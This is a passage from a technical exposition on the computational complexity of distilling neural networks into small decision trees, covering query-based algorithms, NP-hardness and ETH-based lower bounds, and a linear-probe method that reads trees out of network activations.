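Blanc and colleagues fixed the problem by trying every variable at each node whose influence is at least some threshold τ. Their algorithm builds the best subtrees for each choice and keeps the best result. This works if few variables reach the threshold and some accurate small tree tests only variables that do.

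Redrawing a variable can change a tree's answer only if the tree tests that variable, so the influences add up to at most the average number of tests. For uniform inputs, this average is at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ variables can have influence τ or above.

Any tree of size s can be turned into an accurate tree that tests only variables with influence at least τ. We replace each test of a variable with influence below τ with one of its two subtrees. With the better choice of subtree, this adds at most τ to the error among inputs that reach the node. An input passes through at most log₂ s nodes on average, so all the replacements together add at most τ · log₂ s to the error, which is at most ε when τ = ε/log₂ s.

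The search stops at depth log₂(s/ε), because very few inputs get any further, and it stores the best subtree for each partial path so that it never solves the same subproblem twice. For a fixed ε, the running time is roughly d² · s^(O(log log s)). When s is polynomial in d, this is d^(O(log log d)), which Blanc and colleagues call almost polynomial. The fastest earlier algorithms, including those that could read a full description of the function, took d^(O(log d)) time.

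For small trees, the guarantee is less helpful than the exponent log log s suggests, though that exponent is tiny for any realistic tree. With this τ, up to (log₂ s)²/ε variables can pass the threshold, while a tree with s leaves depends on at most s − 1 variables. At ε = 0.1, the first bound drops below the second only when the tree has about a thousand leaves, a size few people would find readable. For smaller trees, the proof gives no better guarantee than searching through all the relevant variables. The algorithm may still do better than its guarantee, since often only a few variables will have much influence.

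Two extensions matter for trained networks. The first handles imperfect matches, since a network rarely matches a small tree exactly, and a mismatch on 10% of inputs is enough for the number of influential variables to grow in proportion to d. Blanc and colleagues smooth the network by replacing its answer at each input with its average over slightly perturbed copies of that input. The tree they return is within ε of the best tree of size s, so under uniform inputs this is agnostic distillation. The second extension covers monotone functions, where changing a variable from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. For these functions, a variable's influence is its correlation with the answer, so the algorithm needs only random examples, not queries.

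| Algorithm | Access | Inputs | Running time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler | examples | any distribution | d^(O(log s)) | tree with up to d^(O(log s)) nodes |
| Mehta and Raghavan | examples | uniform | d^(O(log s)) | tree of size s |
| Kushilevitz and Mansour; Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon | queries | any, since the copy is exact | polynomial in d and 2ʳ | formula |
| Greedy splitting | queries | uniform | poly(d) · s^(O(log s)) | tree with up to s^(O(log s)) nodes |
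| Blanc and colleagues | queries | uniform | poly(d) · s^(O(log log s)) | tree of size s |

### Beyond uniform inputs

The remaining step was to find a query algorithm that returns a tree in time polynomial in d, s and 1/ε. The same group posed this as an open problem in 2022, and it was open even if the tree could be larger than s. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) still relied on the 2021 running time for this task.

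That work also addresses a weakness shared by all the uniform-input results. Their guarantees apply only when the inputs are uniform, and real data seldom are. It gives a *testable* learner, which first checks the inputs and then either rejects them or returns a tree whose guarantee holds. Its running time is (d/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))). Because d is again in the base of the power, checking the assumption loses most of the time that queries had saved.

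Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, instead relax the assumption and analyse greedy splitting when the variables are independent but each has its own probability of being 1. If the best tree has depth r and average depth Δ, the greedy tree's size is at most about exp(Δ · r · log(e/ε)). For balanced trees this slightly improves on the 2020 bound, and the method doesn't need to know the size of the best tree in advance. The result helps explain why greedy programs work as well as they do, but it is far too weak to predict the size of any particular tree. For a full tree of depth 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10³⁶, whereas a tree that tests all 31 relevant variables on every path has about two billion leaves. Independence is also a strong assumption, since a patient's weight and blood pressure, for instance, tend to be correlated.

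For arbitrary distributions, finding a tree of the right size is NP-hard even with queries. Boix-Adserà's polynomial-time algorithm does better only because it uses the network's activations.

### Learn first, distill later

Juntas give the clearest case for Boix-Adserà's approach. The hard part of learning a junta is finding out which variables matter. *Learning Juntas* (2012), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, summarizes the task as "just find one relevant variable and you're done", because the learner can then split the examples by that variable and solve two smaller problems of the same kind. Training a network already completes this search, and 304 evaluations of the trained network are enough to recover the result.

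Distilling by queries doesn't reduce the total computation for someone who starts with only data, because training still has to find the variables from random examples. Beretta notes that networks trained by gradient descent run into the same dᵏ barrier as other methods. Boix-Adserà adds that training can be faster when the function has a hierarchical structure, but that speedup is in training rather than distillation. Only someone who receives the trained network avoids the search through random examples. They avoid it because they can query the function, which doesn't require a network. A scientist who could set all 1,000 variables in an experiment and observe the outcome could run the same binary search.

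The queries are also the weakest part of the argument, because the binary search relies on the network's answers to made-up inputs. Boix-Adserà's theorem covers networks that compute a k-junta on *every* input. But training gives a network good answers on typical data, and an input that combines half of one patient's values with half of another's may be nothing like that data.

For example, suppose that a network computes the OR of all 1,000 variables. In the data, half of the inputs are all zeros, and the rest each have a few 1s, including at least one among x₁ to x₅. On this data the network agrees perfectly with a 5-junta, the OR of x₁ to x₅. But the 222 random inputs at the start of the search each contain about 500 ones, so the network outputs 1 on all of them and the search returns the constant 1, which is wrong on half of the data. Starting the walks from real data doesn't solve the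 problem, because a walk from the all-zero input to one with 1s at x₃ and x₇₀₀ may well end at x₇₀₀, which is not in the junta.

The right five variables here are ones chosen so that every input with answer 1 contains at least one of them. Choosing them is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard in general. Assuming a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Koch and colleagues used this connection to show that when a function is a k-junta only on typical data, finding the junta takes time d^(Ω(k)), even for an algorithm that has the function's complete circuit and a program that generates the data. The refutation that Fortnow reports removed the support for this bound, but set cover is still NP-hard.

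Networks that differ only slightly from a junta are easier to handle. If the network matches the junta on 99% of random inputs, a binary search can end at a variable that affects only the network's mistakes. The learner can catch most of these cases by estimating the influence of each variable it finds and dropping those with very little, though this may also drop a real variable that seldom matters.

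## Why finding a small decision tree stays hard even with full access to the model

In the last section, binary search failed on a network that computes the OR of 1,000 variables because the search evaluates the network on inputs unlike the data. Someone who could read the network and knew exactly how the data arise would not need such inputs. In 2022, Koch and colleagues showed that finding a small tree can be hard even with all this information. Several of their bounds depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and so lost their support in October 2026, but other hardness results for the same task need weaker assumptions and still hold.

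### DT-Construction

Koch and colleagues call the task DT-Construction. The algorithm receives a circuit that computes f, a generator for D (a program that turns random bits into inputs with distribution D), a size s and an error ε. Some tree of size s is guaranteed to agree with f on every input that D can produce. The algorithm must output a tree that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. This tree may have any size, though an algorithm that runs for t steps can't output a tree with more than t nodes.

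This problem is distillation into trees with full access to both f and the generator. Since a circuit is also a neural network, the algorithm has representation access to f. It can draw any number of samples from the generator, and it can also read the generator's code, which PAC-distillation does not allow. The promise guarantees that a good tree exists. The only remaining difficulty is translating f into a tree, which is computational rather than statistical. If that is hard here, distilling arbitrary neural networks into trees is at least as hard, whatever access the algorithm has to the network.

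These papers count a tree's leaves instead of its nodes. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so this makes no real difference to the bounds.

### How a small tree solves set cover

Suppose that a hospital can run d tests on each patient. Half of the patients are healthy and negative on every test, and each ill patient is positive on at least one. A network that answers 1 whenever any test is positive, the OR of all d variables, is always right. Here is a case with three tests and four kinds of ill patient:

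| x₁ x₂ x₃ | Share of patients | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1/8 | 1 |

The hospital wants the smallest panel of tests that detects every ill patient. Here x₁ and x₂ are enough, but x₁ and x₃ miss the last kind of patient. Finding the smallest panel is the set cover problem, where each test covers the patients who are positive on it.

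A panel of k tests gives a tree with k + 1 leaves, which runs the tests in order and answers 1 at the first positive result. Conversely, in any tree that makes no mistakes, a healthy patient, for whom every test is negative, follows a path that ends in the answer 0. The tests on that path must form a complete panel, because any ill patient they missed would follow the same path and also get 0. So anyone who can find the smallest tree can also find the smallest panel.

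This network is a single OR gate, and anyone who reads it understands it completely. The difficulty comes from the relation between the network and the data, not from obfuscation.

But so far the argument shows only that the *smallest* tree is hard to find. A somewhat larger one is easy to find by repeatedly adding the test that catches the most ill patients still missed. This greedy method finds a panel at most about log *n* times as large as the smallest, where *n* is the number of ill patients. Since DT-Construction accepts trees of any size, a hardness proof has to turn this modest factor into a much larger one.

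### Amplifying the gap

Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007), in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*, replaced each variable xᵢ with a block of ℓ new variables whose parity is xᵢ. The new variables are otherwise random, so any ℓ − 1 of them reveal nothing about xᵢ. The network becomes an OR of d parities, which is still easy to read.

If a panel of k tests exists, kℓ of the new variables determine the answer, and a tree with 2^(kℓ) leaves computes it. Now suppose instead that the smallest panel has k′ tests. Koch and colleagues proved that every tree with fewer than 2^(k′ℓ/8) leaves is then wrong on at least a fraction 1/(4N) of inputs, where N is the number of tests plus the number of kinds of ill patient. Their proof has three steps:

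1. A small tree has short paths on average. Within a block, the bits look like fair coin tosses until the last one, so an input follows any particular path of q tests with probability at most 2^(−q/2). It follows that a tree with L leaves makes at most 2 log₂ L tests on average.
2. A tree for the new variables gives a much shallower tree for the old ones. Choose one position in the blocks, fill all the other positions with random bits, and let the chosen bit make each parity come out right. Tests at the other positions now have known answers, so they drop out of the tree. At the least-tested position, only a fraction 1/ℓ of the tests remains on average. For some choice of the random bits, the resulting tree makes at most 4 log₂ L / ℓ tests on average, and its error is at most twice the original error.
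3. A tree for the old variables needs long paths. If its error is below the share of a single kind of ill patient, it makes no mistakes at all, so it runs at least k′ tests on every healthy patient. Half of the patients are healthy, so the average is at least k′/2.

Putting these together gives 4 log₂ L / ℓ ≥ k′/2, or L ≥ 2^(k′ℓ/8).

For example, suppose ℓ = 4. If a panel of 5 tests exists, a tree with 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, is enough. If the smallest panel has 80 tests, an accurate tree needs at least 2⁴⁰ leaves, about a trillion. The panel is 16 times larger, but the tree is at least about a million times larger. In general, if a tree of size s is enough for one panel size, then when the smallest panel is 8c times larger, an accurate tree needs size at least s^c.

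A fast algorithm for DT-Construction could therefore distinguish the two cases. We would run it for a limited time and estimate its tree's error on fresh samples. An accurate tree would mean that a small panel exists, because the algorithm could not have output a tree with a trillion leaves in that time.

The argument works only when the allowed error is extremely small. If 1% is acceptable, these particular networks are easy to distil. Suppose a panel of five tests exists. Each greedy choice then catches at least a fifth of the ill patients still missed, so after 20 choices at most 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of the ill patients are still missed, which is about 0.6% of all patients. After amplification, the same 20 tests give a tree of size at most s⁴, where s is the size of the perfect tree. So the reduction shows that being right about rare inputs is hard, but it does not by itself show that rough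 copies are hard to find.

### The 2022 bounds and the refutation of ETH

Koch and colleagues combined this reduction with earlier results on how hard it is to approximate set cover, and obtained two bounds on the running time of DT-Construction at ε = 1/d:

- If the algorithm may return a tree of any size, it needs time d^(Ω̃(log log s)) when s = d. The tilde means that the exponent leaves out a smaller factor, here log log log s.
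- If it must return a tree of size s, it needs time d^(Ω(log s)). This holds for values of s much smaller than d.

Both bounds hold even if f agrees with a junta of only log₂ s variables under D, and even if the algorithm may return a DNF within the same size limits instead of a tree. When d = s = 1,000, d^(log log s) is about 10¹⁰, while Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes about d^(log s), or 10³⁰, steps. So even while the first bound had support, it was far below that algorithm's running time.

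Both bounds assumed the randomised form of ETH, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT, including randomised ones, needs time 2^(cv) on formulas with v variables, for some constant c > 0. Fortnow gives the running time of the OpenAI algorithm that refuted the hypothesis as

2^(O(v · log log v / √log v))

times a polynomial in the length of the formula. The fraction log log v / √log v shrinks towards zero as v grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cv) for every c. It uses no randomness, so it refutes the randomised hypothesis as well. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion independently. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

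None of this makes trees easier to find today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every formula that could fit in any computer's memory. The algorithm also doesn't directly give a faster method for DT-Construction in theory. The obvious way to write the search for a panel as a 3-SAT formula adds new variables for every patient, and when the panel is small, these add more running time than the algorithm saves. Fortnow similarly points out that the algorithm gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem.

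He also notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. DT-Construction may well take time d^(Ω(log log s)), or much more, but the 2022 proof no longer gives a reason to believe it.

### What survives for networks that match a tree only on the data

The older bound of Alekhnovich and colleagues still stands. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm properly learns decision trees, even if it may return a larger tree, and the same construction covers DT-Construction. Later papers, including those of Koch and colleagues, list this result as depending on ETH, but the original theorem assumes only that no randomised algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(v^λ) for any λ < 1. The October algorithm does not violate this weaker assumption. It reduces the exponent from v to roughly v/√(log v), ignoring the log log v factor, but a violation would require dividing v by a power of v,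 such as v^0.01, which eventually outgrows every power of log v.

So unless SAT has far faster algorithms than anyone has found, no polynomial-time method can turn every network that matches a small tree on its data into an accurate tree.

The last section's d^(Ω(k)) bound for juntas also still holds, because Koch and colleagues gave a second proof that doesn't use ETH. This proof assumes only W[1] ≠ FPT, which implies that no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a graph in time bounded by a function of k times a fixed power of the graph's size. The assumption would be false if an algorithm could find a k-junta that matches f under D in time d^(o(k)) times a polynomial in 1/ε, where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

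ETH implies W[1] ≠ FPT, so the refutation of ETH removes one argument for that claim. But W[1] ≠ FPT could still be true, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't by itself give a fast way to find connected points.

Assuming a conjecture about set cover, Koch and colleagues also proved a lower bound of d^(Ω(log s)), which matches Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's running time and holds for output trees of any size. Roughly, the conjecture is that no algorithm much faster than trying every set of k tests can distinguish an instance with a panel of k tests from one whose smallest panel is larger by nearly the logarithmic factor that the greedy method achieves. The refutation of ETH leaves this conjecture open but weakens the case for it, because Koch and colleagues cited bounds based on ETH as evidence and thought it plausible that ETH would turn out to imply the conjecture.

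Koch and colleagues also considered deciding whether a small tree exists, which someone might want to know before trying to distil. The algorithm again receives the circuit and the generator. It must distinguish functions that some tree of depth r computes under D from functions on which every tree of depth r does barely better than guessing. They showed that under ETH this takes time exponential in some fixed power of r. Their proof starts from the ordinary set cover problem, which has a polynomial-time reduction from SAT, so they could replace ETH with the much weaker assumption that SAT needs time at least 2^(v^c) for some c > 0, however small. The new algorithm does not come close to contradicting this.

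### Nearest codewords, and trees that barely beat guessing

The set cover reduction shows little about hardness when the tree is allowed errors as large as 1%. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) closed this gap in *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* with a reduction from a different problem.

An error-correcting code is a set of bit strings, the codewords, chosen to be far apart. The sender transmits a codeword, noise flips some of its bits, and the receiver looks for the nearest codeword. In a linear code, adding two codewords bit by bit modulo 2 gives another codeword. Finding the codeword nearest to a received string is NP-hard for linear codes in general.

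The connection with trees uses a network that computes the parity of the variables where a received word of length d has a 1. The data are random strings that share an even number of 1s with every codeword. On these inputs, adding a codeword to the received word changes which variables are in the parity but not its value. So for every codeword, the parity of the variables where it differs from the received word matches the network on all of the data. The nearest codeword gives the parity with the fewest variables.

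The simplest code has just two codewords, all 0s and all 1s. Suppose d = 1,000 and the received word has a 1 everywhere except in the last position. The network computes the parity of x₁ to x₉₉₉. The data are the strings with an even number of 1s, on which this parity always equals x₁₀₀₀. A tree that tests only x₁₀₀₀ therefore matches the network on these data, even though the network depends on 999 other variables. Finding the nearest codeword is easy for this code, but not for codes in general.

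A parity that does not match the network on all of the data disagrees with it on exactly half, whereas a panel of tests that misses a few patients is still nearly right. If no codeword lies near the received word, then no parity of few variables has any correlation with the network's answers. A shallow tree is a weighted sum of such parities, as in Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm, so it has no correlation with the answers either. Replacing each variable with a block of ℓ variables, as before, extends this result from shallow trees to small ones.

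If W[1] ≠ FPT, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a tree that does even slightly better than guessing, with accuracy ½ + 1/poly(d), although a perfect small tree exists. Koch and colleagues state this for learners that see only labelled examples. It also holds for DT-Construction, because the network in the reduction is an explicit parity of blocks and the data are easy to generate, so the algorithm can be given both.

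They also gave stronger bounds for algorithms that return trees of polynomial size, namely d^((log d)^Ω(1)) under ETH and d^(Ω(log d)) under Gap-ETH. Gap-ETH is the stronger hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. It has been refuted along with ETH, so neither bound is supported any more.

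Whether Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm is close to optimal is therefore unsettled. The assumption that W[1] ≠ FPT rules out a polynomial-time algorithm but gives no lower bound near d^(log s). Koch and colleagues also showed that an algorithm for learning trees in time d^(o(log s)) could be used to find a codeword at most about log d times as far from a given word as the nearest codeword is. This would take time d^(o(k)), where k is the distance to the nearest codeword. The best efficient algorithms they cite achieve only a factor of about d/log d. They note that the connection can be read as a reason to think faster tree learning is impossible or as a new way to design decoding algorithms, and there is no consensus on which reading is right.

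### When the network is a small tree on every input

All of the reductions so far use networks that, like the OR network, match a small tree only under D. Whether the match also holds elsewhere makes no difference to a learner that has only labelled examples, since it never learns what f does there. With queries or weights, a learner can recover a k-junta after a few hundred evaluations if the network computes it on every input, but can take time d^(Ω(k)) if the network matches it only on its data.

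A reduction from set cover can't show that finding a small tree is hard when the network matches one on every input. Such a network would have to compute the OR of the tests in a smallest panel, and d queries, each with one variable switched on, would reveal those tests. Building the network would also require knowing the smallest panel, so the reduction would have to solve set cover first.

In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) avoided both problems by starting from the vertex cover problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding a smallest one is NP-hard. Their function has one variable for each point and outputs 1 only if the variables set to 1 are exactly the two ends of some edge. Anyone with a list of the edges can compute the function, so answering queries doesn't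 require finding a cover.

The size of the smallest tree, however, depends on the vertex cover. On the path where every test returns 0, the tree has to test at least one endpoint of each edge. If it tested neither endpoint of some edge, the input with 1s at only those two endpoints would follow the same path as the all-zero input, but the tree must give these two inputs different answers. The vertices tested on this path therefore form a vertex cover.

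For a graph with p points and q edges, a cover of size k gives a tree with at most k + q + pq leaves. If every cover has at least k′ points, every tree has at least k′ + q leaves. Suppose two graphs each have 100 points and 150 edges, but the first has a cover of 60 points and the second has none smaller than 66. The first has a tree with at most 15,210 leaves, and every tree for the second has at least 216. These ranges overlap, so the size of the smallest tree may not be enough to tell the graphs apart. Koch and colleagues removed the overlap by adding ℓ more blocks of variables, which multiplies every term in the bounds except pq by ℓ + 1. When ℓ + 1 = 10,000, the first graph has a tree with at most 2,115,000 leaves, and every tree for the second has at least 2,160,000.

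These figures are for trees that compute the function exactly. To cover trees that make mistakes, Koch and colleagues identified a small set of inputs such that any tree that is correct on all of them must be large, and made D a distribution over that set. With a more careful choice of D, the proof works for a constant error rate. So no polynomial-time algorithm with queries always returns an accurate tree of size s, unless SAT has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm (NP = RP). The task stays hard if the algorithm receives f as a circuit, or even as a decision tree that is larger than necessary.

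The new 3-SAT algorithm from October doesn't weaken this result. The reduction from SAT roughly squares the size of the problem, so a tree-finding algorithm with running time 2^(d^0.4) would solve SAT in time about 2^(v^0.8), far faster than the new algorithm does.

Few people would mind a tree that is 1% larger than necessary, and the 2023 proof left open whether an efficient algorithm could return a tree of size 2s. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning*, showed that finding a tree within any constant multiple of s is NP-hard. They took r separate copies of the function and combined their outputs by parity. If tree sizes for one copy differ by a factor of 1 + δ between the two cases, tree sizes for the combination differ by about (1 + δ)^r. At δ = 0.1, eight copies turn a 10% difference into more than a factor of two.

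The reduction takes time d^(O(r)), so it runs in polynomial time only if r is constant. Under the stronger assumption that SAT has no randomised quasipolynomial algorithm, r can grow, and the factor rises to 2^((log s)^γ) for any γ < 1. This factor grows faster than any power of log s but slower than any positive power of s. The October algorithm's running time is far from quasipolynomial, so it doesn't refute this assumption either.

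These results don't rule out a polynomial-time query algorithm that returns a tree of size s² when f equals a small tree on every input. As the last section explained, queries are enough to find an exact formula for a shallow tree. That formula specifies the function completely, but writing the function as a tree close to the smallest size remains hard.

| Result | Where f matches the small tree | Tree the algorithm may return | What it rules out | Assumption | Support now |
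|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alekhnovich and colleagues | under D | any size | polynomial time | SAT has no 2^(v^λ) algorithm with λ < 1 | intact |
| Koch and colleagues, 2022 | under D | any size | less than d^(Ω̃(log log s)) | randomised ETH | lost |
| The same | under D | size s | less than d^(Ω(log s)) | randomised ETH | lost |
| The same | under D | any size | less than d^(Ω(log s)) | set cover conjecture | open, with less evidence |
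| The same, for juntas | under D | a k-junta | d^(o(k)) | W[1] ≠ FPT | intact |
| Koch and colleagues, 2024, codewords | under D | any size, barely better than guessing | polynomial time | W[1] ≠ FPT | intact |
| The same | under D | polynomial size, barely better than guessing | less than d^((log d)^Ω(1)) or d^(Ω(log d)) | ETH or Gap-ETH | lost |
| Koch and colleagues, 2023 | all inputs | size s | polynomial time | NP ≠ RP | intact |
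| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | all inputs | any constant times s | polynomial time | NP ≠ RP | intact |

Networks trained on data are closer to the "under D" rows, since training shapes a network's answers only on inputs like those it has seen. But the hard cases behind those rows pair a very simple network with an artificial distribution, which is not typical of training, and no part of the network corresponds to the small tree. The OR gate combines all 1,000 variables at once, without singling out the five that would be enough. If a network had learned intermediate features that correspond to parts of the tree, an algorithm that reads the weights could use them, and none of these proofs would apply to it.

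## Reading a decision tree out of a network's internal representation

Boix-Adserà designed an algorithm for networks that have learned such features. If a network computes a decision tree and its activations satisfy one assumption, the algorithm returns the tree in explicit form.

### The linear representation hypothesis for trees

On an input x, a network with m internal neurons produces a list of m numbers, its activations φ(x). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

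w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that probes can recover certain features of the input exactly. For every feature g in a given set, there must be a coefficient vector w, with norm ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₘ²) at most τ, such that w·φ(x) = g(x) for every input x.

For a decision tree, the features are the clauses along its paths. The function AND_S(x) is 1 when every literal (a variable or its negation) in the clause S is true, and 0 otherwise. The small tree from the background section outputs x₂ if x₁ = 0 and x₃ if x₁ = 1. It has seven clauses: the empty clause, ¬x₁, x₁, and one for each of the four leaves. A network that computes this tree satisfies the hypothesis if seven fixed lists of coefficients turn its activations into the truth values of these clauses on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The simplest such network has one neuron for each clause,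 so each probe needs a single coefficient of 1, and τ = 1. In a trained network, the information about each clause would probably be spread across many neurons.

The strength of the assumption depends on the product τB, where B is the largest length of φ(x) over all inputs. The assumption would rule out almost nothing without the bound τ, or with a bound on τ alone, because doubling every activation halves the coefficients that a probe needs. For example, adding an idle neuron for every clause of up to r literals makes any network satisfy the hypothesis with τ = 1. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, that takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ extra neurons. About 8 × 10¹² of them are active on any input, which raises B to nearly three million. The algorithm's running time grows with m, τ and B, so the extra neurons give no advantage.

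Checking the hypothesis for the leaves is enough, because the clause of an internal node is the sum of the clauses of the leaves below it. In the small tree, for example, x₁ equals (x₁ AND x₃) + (x₁ AND ¬x₃), because exactly one of these clauses is true whenever x₁ = 1. A network that encodes every leaf therefore also encodes every internal node, though the coefficient vector may be longer by a factor of up to the number of leaves.

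φ can be chosen in more than one way. In his experiments, Boix-Adserà uses all of the internal activations, but the last hidden layer is another option. Le and Weber recommend the smallest set of activations that still satisfies the hypothesis, since m affects the running time.

### The theorem

Take the class of networks that compute a tree of size s and depth r and whose activations satisfy the hypothesis for that tree's clauses. Boix-Adserà proved that an algorithm can (ε, δ)-distil this class into trees of size s and depth r, for every distribution D, in time polynomial in

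d, m, s, 2ʳ, τ, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ)

Each evaluation of the network counts as one step. The number of samples from D is polynomial in s, 1/ε, log(d/δ) and log(τB). If D is uniform, the factor 2ʳ disappears from the running time.

For a full tree, in which every path has length r, 2ʳ is smaller than s, so it adds nothing, but it matters for long, thin trees. For example, a tree that tests 30 variables in turn and stops at the first 1 has only 61 nodes, but 2³⁰ is about a billion.

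Le and Weber note that it is unknown whether any algorithm can learn trees of depth r from random examples alone in less than d^(O(r)) time. In the theorem, the exponent of d does not depend on the tree's depth.

### Phase 1: finding the clauses

The algorithm does not know which clauses belong to the tree, but it can test any candidate clause S with a linear probe. It draws uniformly random inputs, works out AND_S(x) for each of them, and runs the network to get φ(x). Then it looks for the coefficients with ‖w‖ ≤ τ that minimise the average of

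(w·φ(x) − AND_S(x))²

This is linear regression with a limit τ on the size of the coefficients. The problem is convex, so standard methods reliably get close to the minimum. If the remaining error is almost zero, the probe accepts the clause. The limit prevents overfitting. Without it, a probe on a network with more neurons than the sample has inputs could typically fit any clause on the sample. The number of inputs a probe needs therefore depends on τ, B and the tolerance, but not on m.

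Probing all 2.6 × 10¹⁴ clauses would take too long, so the algorithm grows them one literal at a time:

1. Start with a list that contains only the empty clause.
2. Probe every clause on the list and discard those that the activations don't encode.
3. Extend each remaining clause by one literal in every possible way. These longer clauses form the next list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clauses have R literals, where R is a depth limit that the user sets.

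This search finds every clause of the tree, except for a small chance that a probe errs on an unlucky sample. Each node's clause adds one literal to its parent's clause, which by assumption the activations also encode.

Suppose that a network's activations are exactly the seven clauses of the small tree, with d = 100 and R = 2. The empty clause passes, because it is always 1 and has its own neuron. Extending it gives 200 one-literal clauses:

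| Candidates | Best fit from the activations | Squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, ¬x₁ | exact | 0 | kept |
| x₂, x₃ and their negations | exact on half of the inputs, ½ on the rest | 1/8 | discarded |
| the other 194 literals | ½ on every input | 1/4 | discarded |

The probe rejects one-literal clauses whose error is 1/64 or more, so only x₁ and ¬x₁ remain. Each has 198 extensions, which gives 396 two-literal clauses, including the four leaves. The algorithm doesn't probe these. In total, it has run 201 probes and collected 597 of the 20,001 clauses with up to two literals.

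Phase 1 makes no use of the network's answers or of samples from D. Both enter in Phase 2.

### Phase 2: assembling the tree

For each clause S that Phase 1 collected, the algorithm uses samples from D to estimate

v_S = E[AND_S(x)(2f(x) − 1)]

The factor 2f(x) − 1 is +1 when the network answers 1 and −1 when it answers 0. So v_S is the probability that S is true and the network answers 1, minus the probability that S is true and it answers 0. If a tree has a leaf at S, the best answer for that leaf is 1 when v_S is positive and 0 when it is negative. The leaf then contributes |v_S| to the value of the tree:

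value = sum of |v_S| over the leaves = 2 · P[tree agrees with network] − 1

The leaves contribute separately, so the algorithm can find the best tree by dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems first and stores the results. Let best(S, t) be the highest value of any subtree with at most t nodes that starts at the clause S. With one node, best(S, 1) = |v_S|. With more nodes, the algorithm tries each variable xᵢ and each way of dividing the other t − 1 nodes between the two branches, and takes the largest

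best(S AND ¬xᵢ, a) + best(S AND xᵢ, b), where a + b = t − 1

or |v_S|, if no split does better. It considers only splits for which Phase 1 collected both longer clauses. It begins with the longest clauses and works back to the empty one, where best(empty clause, s) is the value of the whole tree.

For the small tree with uniform inputs, v_S is ¼ at the two leaves that answer 1 and −¼ at the two that answer 0. It is also ±¼ for the clauses x₂, ¬x₂, x₃ and ¬x₃, but it is 0 for x₁ and ¬x₁. The results are:

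| Nodes allowed | Best tree | Value | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant answer | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | "answer x₂" or "answer x₃" | ½ | 75% |
| 5 | nothing better than three nodes | ½ | 75% |
| 7 | the small tree | 1 | 100% |

Testing x₁ is useless by itself, so a greedy algorithm, which looks only one step ahead, would start with x₂ or x₃. The dynamic program compares complete trees, so it puts x₁ at the root.

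The distribution D affects only the values v_S. In the earlier example where x₁ = 1 on 10% of inputs, v_S for the clause x₂ rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

In Boix-Adserà's analysis, the algorithm estimates each v_S to within ε/s. In this example, with ε = δ = 0.01, that takes about 12 million samples by a standard bound. The algorithm needs far fewer if it uses the same samples for every clause. The value of a tree then depends only on its agreement with the network on those samples, and since the true tree agrees on all of them, so does the tree the algorithm returns. There are about 16 million trees with at most seven nodes and depth at most two over 100 variables, so about 2,100 samples suffice by the formula in the background section.

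### Why few clauses survive

The search is fast only if the probes reject most clauses. Boix-Adserà guarantees this with a lemma about how many clauses a network can encode at once. Consider a collection of clauses with k literals each. Suppose that for every one of them there are coefficients with ‖w‖ ≤ τ that fit it on uniform inputs with a root-mean-square error of at most 2^(−k−2). Then the collection has at most

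2^(3k+4) · τ² · E‖φ(x)‖²

members.

His proof bounds the determinant of a single matrix from below and from above, and then combines the two bounds. A shorter argument uses the fact from Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm that every function of binary variables is a weighted sum of parities:

1. *Each clause contains its own parity.* With yᵢ = +1 when xᵢ = 0 and yᵢ = −1 when xᵢ = 1, every literal is (1 + yᵢ)/2 or (1 − yᵢ)/2, and an AND of k literals is the product of k such factors. Multiplying out gives the parity of all k variables a weight of ±1/2ᵏ.
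2. *The activations must contain that parity too.* If w·φ(x) equals the clause, the parity has to come from the activations. Since w has length at most τ, the squared weights of the parity in the m activations must add up to at least 1/(4ᵏτ²).
3. *The activations have room for only so many parities.* In each activation, the squared weights of all parities add up to its mean square. Over all activations together, the total is E‖φ(x)‖². There is therefore room for the parities of at most 4ᵏτ²E‖φ(x)‖² different sets of k variables.
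4. *Each set of variables gives 2ᵏ clauses,* one for each choice of negations, so the activations can encode at most 8ᵏτ²E‖φ(x)‖² clauses exactly.

A fitting error of 2^(−k−2) can hide at most a quarter of a parity's weight, which raises this bound by a factor of 16/9. The lemma has a factor of 16 in the same place. With τB = 10, the two versions give:

| Literals k | Most clauses that can pass, by the lemma | By the shorter argument | All clauses, d = 100 | All clauses, d = 1,000 |
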